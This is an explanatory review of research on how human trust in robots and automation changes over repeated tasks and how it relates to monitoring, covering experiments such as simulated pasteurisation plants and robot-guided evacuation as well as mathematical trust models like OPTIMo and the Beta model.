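# Trust in repeated human-robot interaction and the need for monitoring

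## What trust and monitoring mean, and how each affects the other

Researchers in human-robot interaction, the field that studies how people work with robots, have studied trust for more than three decades. The topic came from earlier research on autopilots, ship navigation and process plants, where the practical question was when an operator should leave a machine alone and when to step in. The same question arises wherever a robot does the work and a person is responsible for the result. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) calls this arrangement supervisory collaboration. The person delegates tasks, oversees how the robot performs them, and has the authority to take control when it does something wrong. The two usually work together more than once, and what the supervisor learns from each task changes how closely she watches the next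 one.

### One supervisor and one delivery robot

Suppose a hospital supervisor has a wheeled robot that carries medicine from the pharmacy to the wards about twenty times a day. Before each run, she can send the robot, which is reliance, or carry the tray herself. Monitoring is finding out what the robot is doing or has done, for example by following it on a camera, reading its log, or ringing the ward to ask whether the right tray arrived. Each check has a monitoring cost, which is the time and effort it takes and the other work she leaves undone. If she sees the robot heading for the wrong lift, she can stop it, correct it or take the tray over. Any of these is an intervention. She doesn't have to check every run, and her check probability is the chance that she checks a given one.

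A robot's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs, regardless of what anyone believes about it. For a robot that delivers trays, this could be how often it brings them to the right place, say 98 times in 100. A user's trust is her willingness to risk harm from the robot's errors because she expects it to perform well. Her trust may not match the robot's trustworthiness.

Trust and reliance often differ, although people tend to use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. In the first week, an operator may send a robot on every run but walk behind it, relying on it completely while trusting it very little. In *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, a thesis on a simulated airport security task with an optional automatic screener, Drzakowski (2005) treats using and monitoring the machine as separate decisions. An operator can misjudge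 whether to use the machine, and then misjudge whether to check it.

A hospital worker may trust a robot and still leave it parked because the ward is next door and loading the robot takes longer than walking. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See that much of the later robot literature builds on, gives lack of time and the effort of engaging a machine as reasons why trust does not always lead to use. The worker's self-confidence also affects whether she uses the robot. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust lean towards manual control. In one driving study the review describes, a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

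A person may rely on a robot without trusting it, for example because the porter is ill and there is nobody else to send. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, warn that an onlooker may mistake such a choice for trust when the person saw no other option. Interventions are also ambiguous. A person may take over because they expect a mistake or because they want to see how the robot responds.

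### Trust as a state of mind

Many definitions of trust in robot research descend from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper about people in organisations. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to do something important, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Because trust is only the willingness, a person can trust without ever taking a risk. Cooperation does not require trust, since an employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts if a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but his staff will not risk bringing him any. Likewise, a robot that takes every tray to the wrong ward is predictable, but that gives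 people no reason to trust it.

Lee and See applied the idea to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Wagner and colleagues prefer to call trust a belief, because that word already has a precise use in game theory and artificial intelligence. Whether trust is a willingness, an attitude or a belief makes less practical difference than one might expect, because all three are mental states that researchers usually measure by asking the supervisor.

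Trust questionnaires draw partly on research on couples, which found that trust rests first on a partner's predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith. Muir, an early researcher on trust in automation, argued that trust in machines develops through similar stages, and some questionnaires therefore include items on all three. For the delivery robot, the items would cover roughly whether the supervisor can tell what it will do on the next run, whether it does so run after run, and whether she would count on it on a floor where it has never been. Trust does not always develop in this order. Lee and See describe operators who had read what the automation was for and began with faith, before they had any record of its performance. A supervisor who has so far read only the manufacturer's brochure is in much the same position.

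The answers give self-reported trust. This measure is valuable because it can separate her opinion of the robot from her confidence in herself, her workload and her lack of alternatives, which her behaviour alone cannot do. But *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) notes that participants may adjust their answers to fit what the experimenter seems to want, and that people report more trust in a robot in artificial situations than they would show under real risk. Most studies also ask only once, after the task, which is a serious gap when the subject is how trust changes from task to task. Researchers can close this gap by asking repeatedly.

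### Trust as less checking

The other tradition looks at what people do. Economists often study trust through games in which one player gives money to another and hopes for a return, and they count giving the money as trust. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) object that this confuses cooperation with trust, which is one of its possible causes. For example, every tray sent by the supervisor with the sick porter would count as an act of trust.

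Their alternative starts from the everyday rule that if I trust you, I don't have to keep checking what you are doing. Perret and colleagues trace this idea through earlier work. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that trust spares people from working out every possible outcome of an interaction. Taddeo, writing on trust in electronic settings, linked greater trust to less effort spent on supervision. Castelfranchi and Falcone defined monitoring as any action aimed at finding out whether another action has succeeded or a state of the world still holds, and they set a "strict" kind of trust directly against it. They also recognised a broader kind of trust. Razin and Feigh (2021) explain in *Committing to interdependence* that this kind includes confidence in laws, contracts and ethics, and that control adds to it. If the hospital inspects the robot every month, the supervisor may trust it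 more as a result.

Trust in this sense is easy to observe by counting how often a supervisor checks the robot. Suppose she checks every run until she has seen thirty good ones, then checks only occasionally. Her trust threshold, the number of good actions she observes before she stops checking every time, is thirty. Later models of trust as reduced monitoring build on this pattern. Counting checks doesn't require asking the supervisor about her trust, and it also works when one software agent supervises another.

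The count does not show why she looks less often. She may trust the robot, or the pharmacy may be short-staffed, or the camera may be broken. A hospital rule may also make her check a robot she trusts completely. More generally, Rezaei Khavas says that a researcher who measures trust by behaviour must first decide, and then show, that the chosen behaviour reflects trust.

Defining trust as reduced monitoring also makes "people who trust a robot watch it less" true by definition, so no experiment can test it. The claim stays testable if "trust" refers to the willingness and "monitoring" to the looking. The last clause of the definition from Mayer and colleagues matters for the same reason, but Razin and Feigh observe that robot researchers have often dropped it. Without that clause, it is hard to distinguish a supervisor who accepts the risk of an error from one who feels safe only because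 she is watching the camera.

Some sociologists would accept neither tradition. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) argues that trust between people requires a mutual commitment and the possibility of betrayal. On that view people merely rely on robots, which can disappoint them but not betray them, though the paper goes on to look for a broader notion of trust that would cover machines. The supervisor must still decide how often to look, since a misplaced tray can harm a patient whether or not anyone meant it. But the argument is a fair warning against borrowing freely from research on human relationships. Lee and See report an experiment in which participants could hand over control of a pump in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Some thought they were delegating to another operator and others to an automatic controller, but the same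 controller ran the pump for everyone. Trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when people thought they were dealing with a machine.

### The loop

One turn of the process goes as follows.

1. The robot makes a run, which goes well or badly.
2. The supervisor learns the result if she looks, or if it reaches her some other way, as when a ward rings to ask where its tray is.
3. What she learns raises or lowers her trust.
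4. Her trust, along with her workload and what is at stake, influences whether she sends the robot again and how likely she is to look.
5. That choice limits what she can learn from the next run.

Lee and See call this a closed loop, and it can produce too much trust or too little. If the supervisor distrusts the robot, she carries the trays herself and gathers little evidence about it, so her trust has no chance to grow. This is a particular problem with machines that carry out actions. An operator can see how well a system highlights possible targets on a screen even if she ignores its advice, but she learns nothing about how well a delivery robot works while it is parked. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason why trust doesn't fully recover after a machine becomes more reliable. Two supervisors at different hospitals with the same robot can therefore start with slightly different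 opinions of it and end up with one using it for everything and the other for nothing.

Trust can also affect monitoring. A supervisor who trusts the robot may check it less often, miss some of its faults, and come to trust it more. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, found that operators of a simulated process plant monitored the automation less the more they trusted it. The finding is not settled, because FORRT's replication atlas lists only one attempt to replicate the study, from 2021, and records it as failed.

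Arithmetic alone shows that a supervisor who checks a robot less often learns less about its errors. If the robot misplaces 2 trays in 100, independently of one another, and nobody reports the errors, it will make about four mistakes over 200 runs. A supervisor who checks every run has roughly a 2% chance of seeing none of them. One who checks a random tenth of the runs has a 67% chance of seeing none, so the robot will most likely appear error-free.

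A supervisor who checks 20 of a robot's 200 hospital deliveries and finds no errors has directly verified only those 20. She will stay suitably unsure about the rest if she keeps this in mind, but she will be misled if she remembers all 200 as good. A lack of complaints from the wards is some evidence that the trays arrived if wards nearly always report missing ones, but it is almost no evidence against errors that a busy nurse would not notice. If she checks less often, she therefore learns less about the robot and will be slower to notice if it gets worse.

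Underestimating a robot and overestimating it differ in how easy they are to correct. A supervisor who underestimates the robot will find out how good it is if she keeps using it under close watch, but not if she has stopped using it. If she overestimates it and has stopped monitoring it, she may not discover her mistake until a failure is obvious enough for her to notice without checking.

### Too much trust, too little, and the price of watching everything

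Calibrated trust is trust that matches the robot's trustworthiness for the task at hand. Over-trust is more trust than the robot merits, and under-trust is less. Lee and See give two cases of over-trust. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control as it flew the plane into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of under-trust is that operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. Researchers call the error that results from over-trust misuse and the one that results from under-trust disuse. Parasuraman and Riley describe misuse as overreliance that can result in failures of monitoring. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues therefore advise calibrating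 trust rather than maximising it.

A supervisor's trust can match a robot's average capability and still be wrong in particular situations. Lee and See call how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability its resolution. If she trusts a robot that errs once in ten runs about as much as one that errs once in a thousand, her trust has poor resolution. They use specificity to describe whether trust reflects differences between a machine's functions and changes in the machine over time. The delivery robot may be excellent in an empty corridor at night and poor in a crowded lift at visiting hour, so a single overall level of trust will be too high for the lift and too low for the corridor.

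Calibrated trust alone does not determine the right amount of monitoring, which also depends on how long a check takes and how serious an error would be. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always catches an error in time, and a misplaced tray of linen takes an hour to put right. Checking saves time only if more than one run in thirty goes wrong. This robot errs once in fifty runs, so checking its linen deliveries takes more time than it saves. If the tray holds insulin, an error is far more serious, and every run is worth checking.

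Complacency means monitoring a robot less than its reliability and the consequences of its failures warrant. A missed failure does not by itself prove complacency, because even a sensible checking policy misses some errors. Lee and See cite Moray for the possibility that operators who seem inattentive are weighing the time and effort of checking against the chance of a fault.

Watching a robot constantly would avoid complacency, but it can use up the time the robot was meant to save. If a supervisor watches all ten minutes of a delivery on camera, she spends about as long as she would have spent carrying the tray herself. Perret and colleagues describe monitoring as an opportunity cost for this reason. Mayer and colleagues had made a similar point about self-directed teams of employees, where trust must replace supervision because direct observation becomes impractical. The objection to constant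 watching is weaker where the robot spares people something other than attention. If it carries samples out of an isolation room, the supervisor can watch the whole trip and still be better off than if she had gone in herself.

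## How trust rises and falls from one task to the next

Experimenters can see how a single good or bad task changes trust only if they ask about trust after every task. Lee and Moray did this in 1992 with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, and several later experiments used the same kind of simulation.

### Faults in a pasteurisation plant

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the 1992 experiment. Participants ran a plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could leave on automatic or control by hand. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

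John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that a fault lowered operators' trust over several trials, even when the fault was brief. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, notes that trust in the 1992 experiment recovered as operators carried on, but not to its earlier level. She also cites driving studies in which trust recovered fully. In one, by Kraus and colleagues, an automated car occasionally asked the driver to take over. Trust dipped just after the request and then went on rising. One possible reason for the difference is that the car announced that it had reached its limit, while the pump in the 1992 experiment just malfunctioned.

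In Muir and Moray's experiments, six male engineering students operated a similar plant, but its pump had persistent errors instead of an occasional fault. The pump could deliver exactly the flow they asked for, miss it by a constant amount, or miss it by an amount that kept changing. Its display could be accurate or wrong in the same two ways. Trust was highest with no error, lower with a constant error and lowest with a varying one. This makes sense, because an operator can learn to allow for a pump that always delivers 10% too much. Muir and Moray also found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, and that distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component but not to other components. By the same pattern, a hospital supervisor who notices that a robot misreports its position might start to doubt its steering but not the automatic doors.

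Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with twelve male students in Japan. Three let the plant crash, so she analysed the other nine. Trust averaged 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 75 when its error varied. Errors in the pumping had no reliable overall effect on trust, although a constant pumping error reduced the plant's output. She found the same pattern in another experiment with engineering students of both sexes. Her operators reacted more to the pump's display than to its actual performance, which is worrying if a supervisor relies mainly on a robot's own log.

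The replication contradicted Muir and Moray on how trust develops. In the original study, ratings of faith in the pump best predicted overall trust at the start, followed by dependability and later predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) found that dependability was the best predictor at every stage, and FORRT records the result for faith as a failed replication. Neither pattern deserves much confidence, because one study had six participants and the other nine, and some ratings in the replication were so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate. The replication also did not measure monitoring, so it neither supports nor weakens the original finding that operators watched the automation less when they trusted it more.

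### When in a run the robot fails

The effect of a failure on trust can also depend on when it happens. In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust*, Desai and colleagues (2013) repeatedly asked people how much they trusted a remote robot while they operated it. The robot's reliability dropped at different points in the run. When the drop came early, trust fell at the time, but a questionnaire after the run did not show the loss. A supervisor who fills in a form on Friday may therefore report much the same trust whether or not the robot performed badly on Monday, even if its failures led her to carry trays herself on Tuesday.

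Desai and colleagues measured the area under the trust curve, which Rezaei Khavas and colleagues explain covers a person's whole experience with the robot. Suppose one operator's trust stays at 70 for an hour, while another's falls to 30 in the first minutes and climbs back to 70 by the end. Their final ratings are equal, but the area under the second operator's curve is smaller.

Manzey and colleagues (2012) gave participants an automated aid that succeeded about twenty times and failed once or twice, and asked about their trust five times along the way. Trust fell sharply after the failures. Jieun Lee cites the study as evidence that an early error reduces both trust and use of the aid.

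### Forty trials with a rating after each

In these experiments, failures were either rare or built into a whole session. Yang and colleagues recruited 75 adults, with an average age of 23, to study what happens when failures are common and whether people judge an aid partly by things it does not control. They used an on-screen decision aid rather than a robot, but their design separates the person's ability, the machine's performance and the final result more cleanly than a robot task usually can.

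Participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. After that, they completed 40 trials, each of which went as follows.

1. The participant saw two pictures and chose the one she remembered.
2. The aid recommended the left or the right picture.
3. She made a final choice and learned whether it was correct.
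4. She rated her trust in the aid on a slider, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it made mistakes but not how often. The researchers subtracted each rating from the next one and sorted the changes by who had been right. They left out two combinations that almost never occurred, in which people abandoned either a correct or a wrong answer that the aid supported.

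| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |

Good advice always raised trust and bad advice always lowered it. These effects were large, with Cohen's d (the size of a difference relative to how much it varies between people) ranging from 0.92 to 1.48 for the rises and from 0.85 to 1.10 for the falls. The falls were bigger than the rises. When the participant's own choices were wrong throughout, bad advice lowered trust by 4.2 points and good advice raised it by 1.6 (d = 0.66). When the participant's own choices were right throughout, bad advice lowered trust by 3.7 points and good advice raised it by 1.2 (d = 0.62).

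The final result also affected trust. When participants had started with the right answer, bad advice lowered their trust in the aid by 5.0 points if they followed it into an error and by 3.7 if they ignored it (d = 0.36). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the advice was equally bad in both cases. Similarly, if a robot takes insulin to the wrong ward and a nurse notices, its supervisor will probably lose less trust in it than if the same mistake had reached a patient. There was no such effect for good advice, since the difference between 1.6 and 1.9 could easily be chance.

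Participants also compared the aid with themselves. Good advice raised trust by 1.9 points when their own first choice had been wrong and by 1.2 when it had been right (d = 0.53). Bad advice lowered trust more when they had known the answer, though the evidence for this was weaker (d = 0.24, p = 0.07). This contrast effect may be fairly sensible, although Yang and colleagues treat it as a departure from rationality. Getting a hard picture right is better evidence of the aid's ability than getting an easy one right, and a person's own failure is some evidence that the picture was hard.

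The aid's overall reliability had no detectable effect on the size of individual changes in trust, but it did affect the final level. After the last trial, trust averaged 57 in the group with the 70% aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid. Yang and colleagues conclude that trust ended lower with the less reliable aids because those aids produced more of the large drops.

### Continuity, negativity bias and stabilisation

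Yang and colleagues connect this work to three regularities. Continuity means trust after a task depends on trust before it. A supervisor adjusts her existing opinion of the robot after each run, so a fault on Monday can still affect her trust on Tuesday. Negativity bias means a failure changes trust more than a success does. Stabilisation means an average person's trust settles as she gains experience with the same robot.

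In the memory experiment, a failure lowered trust about as much as three successes raised it. By that rough measure, a machine that is right three times in four would leave trust about where it started, and a more reliable one would raise it. The delivery robot makes forty-nine good deliveries for every bad one, so its supervisor's trust would have ample time to recover between errors, and negativity bias would do little to stop her from over-trusting it. Participants in the memory experiment also learned the result of every trial, unlike a supervisor who checks one run in ten.

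It is also unclear whether "bias" is the right word. Suppose a supervisor keeps a running average of how often the robot succeeds. If the average is m after n runs, then

- a success raises it by (1 − m)/(n + 1);
- a failure lowers it by m/(n + 1).

If an observer keeps a running average m of a machine's successes, a failure moves it m/(1 − m) times as far as a success. For a machine that succeeds 80% of the time, this is four times as far. An even-handed observer would therefore seem to react more strongly to failures, because they are rarer and so more informative. A three-to-one ratio with aids that were right 70% to 90% of the time is not clear evidence that people reacted unreasonably. The participants, however, were not just keeping an average. If they had been, the ratio should have been a little over two for the 70% aid and nine for the 90% aid, but Yang and colleagues found no sign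 that the changes depended on reliability. Guo, Yang and colleagues have built the three regularities into a model that represents trust as a Beta distribution, a range of possible values that shifts with each success or failure.

The same arithmetic shows why stabilisation is both useful and risky. As n grows, each new run moves the average less. A failure after 9 good runs lowers it by 10 percentage points, but one after 99 good runs lowers it by only 1. That is reasonable if the robot's reliability stays the same. But if the robot starts to fail half the time after those 99 good runs, the average is still about 92% after another 20 runs. Real supervisors would probably react faster. In Lee and Moray's experiment, operators' trust still fell sharply as late as trial 40. Stabilisation therefore seems to describe the small ups and downs of routine work better than the reaction to an obvious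 fault.

### Differences between people

Averages can hide differences in how people behave. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) studied 45 people who each guided a simulated soldier through 100 houses with advice from a drone. At each house, the drone recommended either going straight in or sending an armoured robot first. Going straight in was faster, but the soldier lost health if there was a threat inside. Sending the robot took about ten seconds and prevented any harm. After every house, participants rated their trust in the drone on a 100-point slider.

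Bhat and colleagues sorted the participants by their average trust and by how well a model fitted to each person could predict it.

- Bayesian decision makers had fairly high trust that changed in a predictable way.
- Disbelievers were also predictable, but their trust stayed low.
- Oscillators changed their trust quickly, which made it hard to predict.

The paper does not state how many people were in each group. Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than the other two groups and were less extroverted than the oscillators. Oscillators were more frustrated after the task than the Bayesian decision makers. It is unclear whether frustration made their trust swing or the swings accompanied a frustrating session. The personality differences come from several tests on a small sample, so they need to be replicated before anyone uses them to decide how to brief a new supervisor. The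 groups also depend on the chosen model, because "oscillator" partly means someone whose trust the model predicts badly.

The experiment shows again that trust can depend on luck. Bhat and colleagues counted the drone's advice as a success if following it produced a better immediate result than doing the opposite. Advice to send the armoured robot into a house therefore counts as a failure if the house turns out to be empty, even if it looked dangerous. They illustrate the measure with one participant, whose trust often fell after a failure and rose after a success. People could likewise lose trust in a delivery robot that waits for a crowded lift to clear if the crowd would have let it through.

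More recent evidence suggests that negativity bias varies a good deal between people. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors. The supervisor could widen the formation to search faster or narrow it to detect survivors more reliably. During two full sessions, participants reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and each change counted as 5 points out of 100. The researchers fitted a model in which good and bad performance could affect trust differently, and grouped people by the results.

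About a third of participants (32.6%) were quick to lose trust and slow to regain it. A majority (59.2%) fell in a roughly symmetric group, and about 8%, or roughly four people, were quick to gain trust and slow to lose it. These results seem to seriously challenge negativity bias as a general rule, but they call for caution because the grouping used only how strongly trust carried over from one moment to the next. Even within the "symmetric" group, poor performance had nearly three times the weight of good performance. Taken literally, the fitted weights for the group that was quick to lose trust would mean that better performance lowered trust, so the model may not describe these people well.

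Williams and colleagues also measured slowdowns rather than failures. They counted performance as poor when the robots had recently found survivors more slowly than the supervisor might expect from their record. A slowdown is less noticeable than a wrong answer or a pump that doesn't respond to a command. People might well respond fairly evenly to gradual changes in a robot's performance and still react strongly when it clearly makes a mistake.

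### Following a robot that has just gone wrong

In the pasteurisation plants, people mostly acted on the trust they reported. Muir and Moray's operators used automation they trusted and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. In John Lee's experiments, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing preferences accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the automatic controllers. The link was weaker in Jieun Lee's replication, where the correlation between trust and time spent on automatic was 0.31. Even so, these studies suggest that people would be wary of a robot that had recently made an obvious mistake.

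In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot first guided each of 26 participants in a non-emergency task, and it guided half of them badly. Minutes later, the researchers staged an emergency with artificial smoke and a fire alarm, and the robot indicated a way out. All 26 participants followed it. In exploratory follow-ups, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave safely the way they had come in.

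One explanation is that a choice is a much less sensitive measure of trust than a rating. The largest average drop in Yang and colleagues' experiment was 5 points out of 100. A drop of that size shows up on a slider, but it only changes a yes-or-no decision for someone already close to refusing. Since everyone followed the robot in the evacuation experiment, the results can't show whether the robot's earlier mistakes made people more hesitant. They may have relied on it despite trusting it less.

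The alternatives to relying on the machine also differed. An operator who distrusted a pump could switch to manual control, which she had practised. A person in a smoky corridor has little time to compare routes, and she may prefer following a robot that seems to be heading for an exit to guessing the way herself. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues describe a model of evacuation by Robinette and colleagues that separates the danger a person perceives around her from the risk suggested by the robot's behaviour and appearance. Greater perceived danger around her could make her follow the robot even if its mistakes had made it seem riskier.

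Participants may also have noticed that the robot guided them poorly in an ordinary task but mistakenly thought this was weak evidence about its ability in a fire, particularly if they assumed it was designed for emergencies. Or they may have suspected that the fire was staged and that the experimenters would keep them safe. Self-reported trust before and after the alarm would help distinguish some of these explanations, though it may be hard to get honest answers from people standing in smoke.

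## Mathematical models that predict trust from experience

Asking a supervisor to rate her trust after every task interrupts her work, and she may not answer when she is busy. Researchers have therefore tried to calculate her trust from events they can record without asking her, mainly the robot's successes and failures. A typical model starts with a level of trust, adjusts it after each task and predicts her rating.

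To fit a model, researchers choose the numbers in its equations that bring its predictions closest to people's trust ratings. A fair test then uses held-out data, meaning ratings left out of the fitting. The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean square error, which is the typical size of the prediction errors, with large errors given extra weight. If trust runs from 0 to 1, an error of 0.10 means that predictions are off by roughly 10% of the scale.

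### Lee and Moray's time-series equation

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings from their pasteurisation plant. It calculates trust on each trial from trust on the trial before, how well the task went, and any faults. In general form it is

T(t) = a·T(t − 1) + b₁·P(t) + b₂·P(t − 1) + c₁·F(t) + c₂·F(t − 1) + error

where T is trust, P is performance, F is the fault and t is the number of the trial. The coefficient c₁ is negative, since a fault lowers trust. Statisticians call this an autoregressive moving average vector model, or ARMAV.

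Because of the first term, a fault continues to affect trust in later trials. Suppose a is 0.6 and a fault lowers an operator's trust by 10 points. If nothing else changes, one trial later her trust is still 6 points lower than it would have been without the fault. The difference is 3.6 points after two trials and less than 1 point after five. When a is below 1, the model predicts that trust always recovers completely eventually. This prediction fits the driving studies better than the 1992 experiment itself, in which trust did not return to its earlier level.

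The equation is also linear, so a given fault lowers trust by the same number of points after ten good trials as after a thousand. It can predict trust above the top of the scale or below the bottom, and researchers have to cut off such predictions by hand.

John Lee's model of when operators use the automatic controllers is an equation of the same kind that also includes their self-confidence and standing preferences. In a further experiment, he found that it still described their use of automation when the faults were different. This is good evidence about reliance, but it doesn't show how accurately the equation predicts trust. Researchers tested that later, when they compared the equation with their own models.

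### OPTIMo

Xu and Dudek introduced OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model) in 2015. It infers a supervisor's trust from both her actions and the robot's. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes the model in full and reports updated results.

Xu tested the model on 21 people, mostly experienced roboticists, who supervised a simulated drone as it followed highways, forest paths and coastlines. They could take over with a gamepad at any moment. Every 5 to 10 seconds the gamepad prompted them to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and after each session they gave an overall rating.

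OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network that represents trust as a hidden quantity changing from moment to moment. It assigns a probability to each of 300 possible trust levels between 0 and 1. All levels start out equally likely because participants found it hard to say how much they trusted a drone they had never used. The model then repeats the following steps for every three seconds of flight.

1. It shifts the probabilities up or down according to how well the drone has just performed and whether that is better or worse than three seconds earlier. It also spreads them out a little, since trust may have changed for other reasons.
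2. It checks whether the supervisor took over. A takeover makes low or falling trust more likely, unless she had another reason, such as wanting the drone to follow a different road.
3. If she pressed a trust button or gave a rating, it raises the probability of the levels that fit her answer.

The centre of the shift in step 1 is

previous trust + ω₁ + ω₂·(performance) + ω₃·(change in performance)

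and Xu fitted the three weights separately for each person. For one participant, each three seconds of good flying raised trust by 0.0064. A first failure lowered it by 0.0118, and each further three seconds of failure by 0.0089. On these numbers he would win back the trust lost in a three-second failure within six seconds of good flying. Four minutes without a fault would take his trust from the middle of the scale to the top, if the model had no other evidence to go on.

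Keeping a set of probabilities is useful when the evidence conflicts. If the drone keeps losing the road while the supervisor keeps reporting more trust, the model can assign probability to both high and low trust instead of producing a single intermediate estimate that fits neither.

Xu fitted OPTIMo to each supervisor's first five sessions and tested it on the last five. The error was 0.16 with updates every three seconds and 0.12 with one update per session. But the model still received the supervisor's takeovers and button presses during the test sessions, so it was predicting her ratings partly from what she had just reported about her trust.

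Xu also checked whether the predictions rose and fell with each person's ratings. They did so to a statistically significant degree for 7 of the 21 participants. A running total of the button presses, adding one for each gain and subtracting one for each loss, did so for 8. Each person gave only five ratings in the test sessions, so neither result is strong evidence, but they do not show that the model tracks changes in trust better than simple counting.

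Xu's data supported including takeovers, since a person's trust ratings were strongly related to how often they took over but only weakly related to the drone's failure rate. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) later combined OPTIMo with the time-series equation and also accounted for how well the person and robot perform together.

### The Beta model

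Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, designed a model to reproduce continuity, negativity bias and stabilisation. It describes a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. One can think of α as her running score for the robot's successes and β as her score for its failures. After each task:

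- a success adds a weight wˢ to α;
- a failure adds a weight wᶠ, usually larger, to β;
- expected trust is α/(α + β).

This model is the running average from the discussion of negativity bias, with two changes. The person starts with some points for success and some for failure before she has seen anything, and failures can count for more than successes.

Suppose a supervisor starts with α = β = 5, so her expected trust in the delivery robot is 0.5. A success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 2 to β.

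| What she has seen | α | β | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 10 successes | 15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 10 successes, 1 failure | 15 | 7 | 0.68 |
| The same, then 6 successes | 21 | 7 | 0.75 |
| 100 successes | 105 | 5 | 0.955 |
| 100 successes, 1 failure | 105 | 7 | 0.938 |
| The same, then 42 successes | 147 | 7 | 0.955 |

After ten good deliveries, one failure costs her 0.07 of trust, and six more successes undo it. After a hundred, a failure costs only 0.017, but she needs to see 42 successes to get back to where she was. At twenty runs a day, that is about two days of deliveries. In general, the number of successes needed to undo a failure is

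(wᶠ/wˢ) × (α/β)

with α and β as they stood just before the failure. The higher her trust, the longer the repair takes, even though the loss is smaller.

Even if failures have a heavier weight, a failure doesn't always change trust more than a success does. If the supervisor starts with α = 5 and β = 15, her trust is 0.25. A success raises it by 0.036 and a failure lowers it by 0.023. The model therefore predicts that someone who already distrusts the robot will react more to a success than to a failure, provided she still uses the robot and sees its successes.

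If the robot succeeds with a constant probability r, expected trust settles in the long run at

r·wˢ / (r·wˢ + (1 − r)·wᶠ)

With weights of 1 and 2, this gives 0.54 for a machine that is right 70% of the time, 0.67 for 80% and 0.82 for 90%. The groups in Yang and colleagues' memory experiment ended at 57, 74 and 82 out of 100, which is fairly close, given that the weights were chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. Whenever failures have the larger weight, trust settles below the machine's reliability. A rating of 0.8 on a trust slider need not mean that the person expects the machine to be right 80% of the time, so this gap is not necessarily permanent under-trust.

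### How Guo and Yang tested it

Guo and Yang used existing data from 39 people who each steered four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. Automatic alerts helped them find the threats and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each person did 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after each trial.

The model has four parameters for each person: the starting values of α and β and two weights. Guo and Yang treated each participant in turn as a new user. They estimated likely parameter values from the complete ratings of the other 38 people. Then they adjusted these values to fit the new user's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and predicted the rest.

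The average error was 0.072. It fell to 0.059 when the model received a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 when it received one only every 25 trials. Extending the initial run of ratings from 5 trials to 40 made less difference, reducing the error from 0.076 to 0.068. For a hospital, this suggests that asking a supervisor for occasional ratings may be more useful than asking for many in her first week.

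Most people's fitted weights were larger for failures than for successes, but the model's accuracy varied considerably between people. Guo and Yang found the same two types, oscillators and disbelievers, that Bhat and colleagues later reported. The oscillators' ratings differed greatly from the model's smooth predictions.

### Refinements of the Beta model

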